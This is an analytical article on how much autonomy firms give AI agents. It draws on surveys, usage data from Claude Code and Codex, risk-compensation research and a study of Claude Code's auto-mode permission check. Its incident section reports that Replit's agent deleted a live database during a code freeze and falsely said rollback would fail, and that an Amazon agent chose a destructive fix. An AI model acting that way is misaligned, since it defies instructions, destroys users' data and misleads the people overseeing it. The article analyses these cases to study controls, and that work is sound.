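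Caylent's survey shows how much an abstract question can exaggerate willingness to give agents autonomy. Although 98% of respondents accepted autonomy under specific conditions, only 8.5% preferred that an agent close a technical incident alone and have people review it afterwards. The largest group, 30.5%, wanted the agent to raise an alert and let a person decide what to do.

In Avanade's survey, 56% of respondents said their robotic process automation, which follows fixed scripts, could act without routine review or approval, compared with 54% for generative AI tools and 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. If firms gave systems autonomy according to their reliability, robotic process automation should be well ahead. Perhaps they don't, or perhaps the managers gave a general impression of AI at their company without thinking much about each kind.

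### Official statistics

Government statistical agencies don't sell AI products, and they survey ordinary firms as well as enthusiastic ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. These figures cover AI of any kind, so the share of US businesses with agents in production must be well under half. Large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

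The Census Bureau also asked why firms had no plans to use AI. In North Carolina, the most common answer was that AI wasn't applicable to the business, followed by not knowing what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Smith notes in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that relevance was a bigger obstacle than cost. One state may not represent the country, but these answers suggest that many firms haven't got far enough with AI to worry about model errors or rollback.

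In the European Union, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that considered AI but don't use it why they don't. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that in 2025, 70% of these firms cited a lack of expertise, 54% cited legal uncertainty and only 18% said AI wasn't useful.

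Legal uncertainty somewhat supports the controls explanation, because it includes not knowing who would be liable for an AI system's mistake. Lack of expertise does not clearly support either explanation, because a firm without experts may be unable to build controls or to tell whether the model works.

The results here also depend on which firms are counted. Euronews (2026) reports, from the same year's Eurostat data, that only 10.5% of businesses with 50 to 249 employees cited a lack of expertise, while 6.4% cited technical problems such as incompatible systems and 5.7% cited cost. These appear to be shares of all businesses of that size, including those that already use AI or have never considered it. Depending on which of the two sources they read, readers could conclude that missing expertise is a widespread problem or a minor one.

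UK firms report fewer obstacles. Martin cites Office for National Statistics figures showing that AI use among businesses with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35%, and that 41% of these businesses reported no barriers to adoption. But businesses using AI had only about 1.6 kinds of AI technology on average, up from 1.4. A firm that uses AI to draft emails may not have met the barriers to letting it issue refunds.

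These statistics all measure whether firms use AI at all, so they are evidence about the ordinary obstacles to adopting an agent, not about how much a firm lets its agent do.

### What stated barriers can reveal

The barrier a respondent names may only be the most recent of several causes. For example, a compliance team might refuse to release a refund agent because it gets 30 of 500 test cases wrong. The executive waiting for the agent may then report a governance delay, as 75% of IBM's respondents did, even though the model's errors caused the delay.

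In Deloitte's 2026 survey of US leaders, 70% said they didn't feel they could "trust and govern" agents, an answer that combines doubts about the model with doubts about the controls. Similar shares said that they lacked unified, accessible data (72%) and that integration was too costly and complex (67%).

The barriers a firm names also depend on how far it has got with adopting agents. A retailer that has never tried an agent may cite a lack of skills. Once it runs a pilot, it will notice errors, and when it considers letting the agent pay refunds, it will worry about liability. Denmark and Finland lead the EU in AI use, yet their medium-sized firms are among the most likely to cite a lack of expertise. More of these firms have probably tried to use AI and found out what expertise they lacked, since they seem unlikely to have fewer experts than firms in countries that use less AI.

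A ranking also can't show how barriers interact. If the retailer needs both fewer errors and a spending limit before it drops the clerk's approval, meeting only one condition leaves the approval in place. Whichever condition the retailer ranks first, the survey would wrongly suggest that meeting it is enough.

The more useful answers are about what firms refuse to allow, who objects and what they plan to buy. Riverbed's respondents didn't want AI to make operational decisions without approval, and VentureBeat's expected to spend more on human review. Both results show that firms are cautious, but neither identifies the cause. Spending more on review may not improve it. Gartner (2026) warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure and fatigue.

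Firms also seem better at predicting whether they will use AI than at explaining why. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared businesses' answers with later results. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. The paper covers reasons for adopting AI, but reasons for holding back may be no more reliable.

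A survey could infer managers' reasons from their choices instead of asking for them. Researchers could show each manager a description of a refund agent, randomly varying its error rate, spending limit and rollback tools, and ask whether they would let it pay customers without approval. Comparing the answers would show how much errors and controls each affect managers' decisions. But the agent would be hypothetical, and managers may be less willing to let a real one spend their company's money.

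## Records of how deployed agents are used and how they fail

Usage logs show how much autonomy people give agents, without relying on managers' memories or opinions. Some of the most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

### Claude Code sessions and a million tool calls

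Anthropic used two sets of records. One covers whole Claude Code sessions, so it shows how long the agent works before it stops and whether the user stopped it. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or sending a message) from agents that customers built on Claude. These agents do more varied work, but Anthropic couldn't link their calls into complete tasks.

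At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions are independent, experienced users would interrupt at least once in about 31% of sessions, compared with 19% for the newer users.

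Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The comparison also overrepresents enthusiasts. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

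In the sample of tool calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made all these judgments. When Anthropic checked them, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when nobody was, so the share of calls with nobody involved was probably higher than 27%. When a person was involved, they didn't necessarily approve the action first.

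The 0.8% figure counts steps instead of tasks, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent makes 124 calls to investigate a complaint and then sends one email, only 0.8% of its steps are irreversible, even if the email promises the customer $20,000. For a refund agent that makes three lookups and one unrecoverable payment, the share is 25%.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A firm following the review-or-delegate rule would involve people more often on complex tasks if mistakes there did more harm. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

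The reasons for stopping point to both errors and missing access. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). When Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to get credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

### The argument for a deployment overhang

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It grew smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during that period.

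Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended only on model capability, turns should have become suddenly longer with each release. Growth was smooth, so other factors probably contributed, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. If users could let an existing model work for longer without waiting for a better one, there was already a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

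Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff using Claude Code, the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, but the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

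### How well the argument holds up

Better models could also have produced smooth growth. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which turns a sudden jump into a week-long climb. People switch to new models at different times and need time to discover what the models can do, just as the retailer in the overnight test doesn't immediately notice that its agent has improved.

Growth was less smooth in a later set of records. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work, studied Claude Code use among its customers in spring 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that the 99.9th-percentile turn stayed around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The jump suggests that new models do affect autonomy, although some users may just have been trying out the new model.

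Long turns don't always involve much work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. The longest turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved code changes) as ordinary ones, but lasted far more than 20 times as long as the median turn.

Changes in who uses the product also affect the results. The longest turns in Anthropic's data became somewhat shorter after mid-January, though nobody suggests that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic notes that the number of users had doubled by mid-February and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If such changes can shorten the longest turns, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

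The results from Anthropic's staff fit the unreliable-models explanation at least as well as the missing-controls one. Models improved between August and December, so people may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's comparison with METR's time horizons is the weakest part of its argument, because the horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so there may be no gap between what models can do and what people let them do. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unattended work. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

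Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field exceeds a few percent. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it and undo changes that go wrong, so even if agents could handle more autonomy in programming than they are given, the same might not be true for refunds or insurance claims.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it earns more when customers' agents do more work. It has since let outside researchers analyze about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic says the researchers are free to publish inconvenient results, and that it could review their work only for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy. This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest, but the researchers still depend on Anthropic's records and tools.

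The study shows that people give the same product very different amounts of autonomy, so the model's ability isn't the only limit. To establish an overhang, Anthropic would also need evidence that longer, less supervised turns produce work good enough to justify the risk.

### Newer usage data

OpenAI has stronger evidence that the user's circumstances matter. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work:

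| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output (the rest is ChatGPT's) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if model capability alone determined adoption, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to relevant files, management expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the agent's work. Some of these factors are controls, and others are ordinary obstacles. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, receive training and work close to the people who build Codex, so the comparison can't show how much an ordinary firm would change if it had better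 controls.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex. Its share of AI output in such departments reached about 20% by early April and then 75% within a month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. The tools were also improving, so training may not explain the whole increase.

People also request larger tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal-account users who sent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight or more hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. But a model estimated those hours from the text of the requests, and the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks. People who send more requests are also more likely to include at least one large task. As The Next Web points out, every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

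*87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study of Microsoft's records from GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. In one week of June 2026, Copilot made 774.7 million tool calls across 13.5 million sessions, or about 57 per session. By comparison, most of the builders surveyed by Pan and colleagues (2025) reported a limit of ten steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a person may send several messages during one Copilot session.

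Public records from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, suggest that people still start most agent sessions. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions with GitHub's cloud agent, records only about 2% of them as automatic responses to failed workflows or to security, quality and coverage alerts. Another 11% began through programming interfaces, chat and other integrations, and some of these may also have been automatic. Daily sessions fell from about 3,000 in early April 2026 to about 840 in September. Models improved over the same months, so better models don't guarantee more use of a particular agent. Some users may have switched to another product.

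People also oversee what the agents produce. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), 88.7% of agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, had only one person overseeing them. Coding agents may therefore work independently in the middle of a task while a person decides what to start and what to accept. But if that person misses a mistake, there is usually no second reviewer to catch it.

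How much an agent does also depends on the person giving the instructions. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. A firm might therefore get more autonomous work from the same model, with the same permissions, if the staff directing it know the subject well.

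In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and likewise found that autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, most wanted agents to be reliable, and more than half of the responses included a request for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or reverse. The respondents weren't a representative sample, but many evidently wanted both better models and better controls.

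Future Claude Code figures will be harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the product's default settings in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check replaces most approval requests on several plans. Autonomy could therefore rise without any change in users' trust.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The app was only a demo, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* says he lost around 100 hours of working time.

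The agent ignored an instruction and also gave false information about how to recover. Lemkin had a working backup, but the agent told him otherwise, which nearly made that control useless.

The missing control was a separate production database. heise online explains that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, so the code freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. If the agent had been unable to reach the production data, it could have ignored the freeze without deleting anything important.

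Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. He announced that Replit was separating development and production databases to prevent such deletions "categorically". He also promised a refund for Lemkin, an investigation and a planning mode in which the agent couldn't change code. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback systems.

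According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables, carry over to the production database. An agent's mistake could still destroy production data if the user publishes without checking. Replit has mostly protected production data while leaving the agent free to act during development.

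### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to the newspaper's account, as reported by The Decoder, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times' unnamed sources, who said engineers had let the agent act "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

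Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says it affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second incident happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

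If the Financial Times is right, the agent's mistake was choosing such a destructive fix. In Amazon's account, the missing control was a correctly configured role limiting what the engineer's tools could do. These accounts are also compatible, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion and a more careful agent might not have attempted it.

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with the same permissions could have caused it, but might have chosen a safer fix. To find out whether the agent added to the risk, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with the same access make such mistakes.

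Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access. This fits its diagnosis that access was the problem, and it goes further than correcting one role because it brings a second person into decisions about live systems. Amazon promotes Kiro and so has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, but peer review would make sense whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

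### Klarna's return to human support

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, about two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive. Klarna said the assistant could do the work of 700 people.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that chatbots weren't as good as people at some jobs. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* called the change a significant reversal and reported that customers were frustrated with the assistant's limitations.

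Klarna described a much smaller change. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still" AI-first and was hiring freelance agents only for its outsourcing division. CX Dive reports that Klarna's AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the assistant launched. According to DevX, the new program for human agents began with only two people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the program would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced workers Klarna still used.

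Klarna therefore seems to have changed how it provided human support without giving the assistant less work. By early 2026, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. (Sacra is an investment research company, so this is weaker evidence than a company filing would be.)

Klarna's case involved no single mistake comparable to the deleted database. The evidence of model error is the reported frustration and Siemiatkowski's remark about quality, which may also have referred to the outsourced human support. Klarna lacked two controls, a measure of quality that counted as much as cost and an easy way for customers to reach a person. It responded by promising customers that they could always reach a human and by testing a new way to staff that service.

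### Why each incident supports both explanations

An agent usually causes harm only when it makes a mistake and nothing stops it. An incident report will therefore usually contain both a model error and a missing or failed control, whichever is more common across firms. In each of the three cases, either a better model or a better control might have prevented the problem:

| Case | How a more reliable model might have helped | How a control might have helped | What the firm changed |
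|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It would have obeyed the code freeze | A separate live database would have been out of reach | Separated the databases |
| AWS | It would have chosen a less destructive fix | A narrower role would have blocked the deletion | Required peer review for production access |
| Klarna | It would have handled difficult inquiries better | Quality checks and an easy transfer to a person would have limited the harm | Promised access to a person and tested a new support team |

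The remedy is better evidence of what the firm thinks went wrong. Replit and Amazon changed what could reach their live systems, which suggests they saw missing controls as the main problem. Klarna's response suggests it thought its support lacked quality and a human option, but not that it considered the assistant too unreliable for most inquiries.

A firm's choice of remedy also depends on what it can change quickly. Replit began separating its databases over a weekend, while making a model follow instructions more reliably could take months. A firm that rents its model from another company may be unable to retrain it. Firms will therefore often add controls even when they think the model was the main problem.

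Replit still doesn't let its agent edit live databases directly, according to its documentation, which lists no exception for better models. If Replit had lifted this restriction for a later model, we could infer that it had restricted the earlier one for being unreliable. For live data, at least, Replit seems to prefer a fixed limit to relying on the model's judgment.

### What public incident records leave out

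The three cases became public in unusual ways. Lemkin posted about the deletion on X, unnamed people spoke to the Financial Times, and Klarna's chief executive gave an interview. The Stack dismissed the Replit incident as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". A firm that quietly restores a database after a similar mistake would probably never make the news.

Kumar and colleagues compiled a registry of 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 285 are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and only five of those involved harm. The other 202 describe real-world attacks or failures that occurred without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. The overall share of records involving harm therefore depends mostly on which kinds of reports the registry includes.

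The same problem distorts comparisons between levels of autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and 8% of those involving agents that needed approval. This gap is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because only two of the records for agents that needed approval describe real-world attacks or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents. The registry also has too little information to analyze whether controls worked.

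News-based records can count events that caused no harm. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with an entry titled *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails*. The entry describes a product launch, but the monitor's AI system labeled it a hazard because the product could later cause harm. All ten articles listed under the entry covered the same launch, yet the system labeled five as hazards and five as background information.

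Serious incidents can also happen outside ordinary business use. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Even a complete list of harmful incidents wouldn't show how often agents fail. Suppose 1,000 retailers run refund agents with good controls and 1% have one serious incident in a year, while 100 retailers run them without controls and 5% do. The list would contain ten incidents from the well-controlled retailers and five from the others, although each retailer without controls is five times as likely to have one. Retailers with poor logs might also miss some of their incidents, which would make their record look better than it is.

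Incident records also leave out firms that never let their agents act alone. A retailer that requires a clerk's approval for every refund will have few public incidents, whether it distrusts the model, lacks a spending limit or can't tell which claims are genuine.

Records of near misses would help, because they include errors that controls caught. Airline staff voluntarily report safety problems to a NASA system, but Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says these reports can't show how often problems occur overall. A retailer could do better by counting every refund its agent proposed, the errors that clerks or spending limits stopped, and the errors found by investigating a random sample of completed payments. Those counts would show how often the model fails and how much each control helps.

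## Whether control tools speed up or slow down risky deployment

A control makes an agent's actions less harmful, but people may respond by letting the agent do more, which economists call risk compensation. For example, once Replit's agent could no longer edit live databases directly, users had less to lose by leaving it to work alone. If firms give agents enough extra autonomy, better control tools could increase the total harm agents do.

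### Seat belts and stock cars

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of US car safety rules. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the legally required safety devices. Peltzman argued that drivers had canceled almost all of this benefit by driving less carefully. He estimated that the rules saved the lives of some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

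Later studies mostly found a much smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some careless driving in response to the devices, but the direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the US government estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully.

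Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis with data up to 2019. Deaths among vehicle occupants were 5% to 9% lower where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. If belted drivers had become more reckless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen, but most estimates show no increase. The exceptions came mainly when the researchers gave larger states more weight. In three of four versions of that analysis, deaths outside vehicles rose after states tightened their laws.

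Compensation seems to be stronger in motor racing. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the US stock-car racing series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. Safer cars led to more crashes, but each driver's chance of injury still fell, according to the summary of their results in The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that a major NASCAR safety rule increased the danger to spectators and pit crews.

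When safety tools lead people to take more risks, a few people may account for most of the increase. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israeli speeding tickets from 2018 with the safety systems in 2.6 million cars. Car models with driver-assistance alerts had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets than otherwise similar models. But this link appeared only in models whose drivers also got many parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of willingness to break rules.

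Health research also suggests that full compensation is unusual. King's College London reports that systematic reviews don't support the fear that preventive HIV drugs and HPV vaccines lead to more unprotected sex. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but the compensation was "at best partial", according to *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*.

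The offset is probably larger when people gain more from taking extra risk. A racing driver might win by driving faster, which is worth more than the few minutes a commuter would save. A retailer that has a clerk check every refund could save most of the cost of those checks by cutting back on them, so its incentive may be closer to the racing driver's.

### Competing developers

Competition adds to the temptation to take risks. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others describe AI competition in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation has built into a web app. In the model, each developer chooses how capable to make its system and how much risk of disaster to accept. With a given technology, it can get more performance only by accepting less safety.

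If researchers discover a cheap way to make systems safer, a developer can keep its performance the same and run less risk, or build a more capable system and run as much risk as before. If its rivals build more capable systems, a developer that keeps its performance the same may lose to them. Competition can therefore cancel the whole safety benefit of the discovery. Total risk can even rise, although Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because the result depends on restrictive assumptions.

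Developers stop trading added safety for performance once they reach a level of performance they can't practically exceed, so any further safety improvement only makes them safer. Oddly, this means a small safety improvement helps most when developers are reckless, because they are already at that limit, while cautious developers still have room to increase performance.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result for states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. If the states aren't yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer will lead states to take more risks, which will weaken or reverse the benefit. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power for competing developers may raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing.

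These models describe developers and states competing over powerful technology, but a retailer can face similar but milder pressure. If a rival's AI agent pays refunds in seconds, customers may not want to wait a day for a clerk to issue one.

There is some evidence that competition affects risky decisions more than the level of risk does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their position in the race explained their unsafe choices better than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. If managers behave like this, firms that are falling behind will deploy agents recklessly with or without better controls. But the controls would do more good than the tradeoff model predicts, because managers who pay little attention to the level of risk won't deploy more recklessly when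 it falls.

### Why partial safety can raise total harm

A firm with no rivals can also compensate, as the autonomy formula shows. In that formula, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread. The harm from unreviewed actions, averaged over all actions, is:

total harm = ah(1 + βa)

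When the firm chooses the level of autonomy that minimizes its own costs, and that level is between 0 and 1, this becomes:

total harm = (c² − h²) / (4βh)

Here is what happens as h falls, with c = 1 and β = 1.5:

| Harm per unreviewed action (h) | Best autonomy (a) | Total harm | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
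| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 refunds and each review costs $2. At first, clerks leave 83 refunds unchecked, and these do $150 of harm. The retailer then buys a rollback tool that halves h. If it still checked as many refunds, the harm would fall to $75. But it now pays to leave 500 refunds unchecked, which raises the harm to $700. The retailer still saves money overall, because it spends $833 less on reviews.

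Total harm peaks when h falls to 0.25. At that point the retailer checks nothing, so it can't give the agent any more autonomy, and any further drop in h reduces total harm. Developers reach the same limit in the safety-performance tradeoff model. But total harm doesn't return to its starting level until h falls to 0.03, about 96% below its starting value.

A more reliable model has the same effect, because halving its error rate also halves h and so raises the harm from $150 to $700. The objection that rollback tools encourage autonomy therefore applies equally to more accurate models.

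The effect on total harm depends on the control, though. An alert that halves β by stopping repeated errors sooner doubles total harm at the starting point, from 0.075 to 0.15. Cheaper review reduces total harm because it lowers autonomy. When h is 0.4, halving the cost of a review cuts total harm from 0.35 to 0.04.

These figures have the same limits as the autonomy formula, including an illustrative β and the assumption that clerks catch every error. They also assume that the retailer correctly calculates its best level of autonomy and adopts it immediately. In practice, a firm may take months to relax its checks, and until then a new control reduces harm.

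### Who bears the harm

The rollback tool can be worth using even if it leads to more harm. If the retailer bears all of that harm, the tool costs it $550 more in wrong refunds but saves it $833 in reviews, a net gain of $283.

Now suppose each error costs customers as much as it costs the retailer, perhaps because the agent also wrongly refuses refunds. The retailer considers only its own losses, so it makes the same decisions as before. Its costs fall by $283, but its customers' losses rise from $150 to $700. Although the tool makes every unreviewed refund safer, it leaves the retailer and its customers $267 worse off in total.

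Full liability would prevent this. If the retailer had to compensate its customers, it would check every refund until it bought the tool, and would then leave only 83 unchecked. Total harm would be $150, and the combined cost would be slightly lower than without the tool.

The harm can spread beyond customers. In the purchasing example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the agent's bad orders also take revenue from a rival supplier, and could endanger workers if the part matters for safety. Neither the supplier nor the workers agreed to let an agent place the orders. Darapaneni and colleagues add that liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to the agent's decision. A firm with a good log might therefore give its agents less autonomy, because the log could make it pay for damage that it could otherwise have denied causing.

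Insurance could speed up risky deployment because it moves the cost of an agent's errors from the firm to the insurer without making those errors less common or less damaging. Firms may then take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied US states from 1970 to 1998 and found evidence that car insurance increased traffic deaths. Liability cover could likewise lead firms to give agents more autonomy without making them safer, unless insurers charge more to firms with weak limits and poor monitoring.

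### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented case of a control tool that changes how people use agents is auto mode, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts before the change. They weren't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, so they were willing to say no when there was more to consider.

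Many users were also already avoiding the prompts. They started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. By June, about half of command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Users also approved more actions automatically as they gained experience.

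To compare people with the tool, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also got worse, stopping about 17% of commands early in the session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

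Human approval would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The tool missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back all the interruptions that the tool was meant to remove.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

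Among customers on team and enterprise plans, those who used auto mode also shipped about 25% more pull requests. In the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

### Selection effects and Anthropic's interest

The tester study is the strongest of these comparisons because it tested people and the tool on the same commands. But the testers were working on somebody else's project, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers who could lose their own work might read the prompts more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users caught four or five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, the tool would still catch more.

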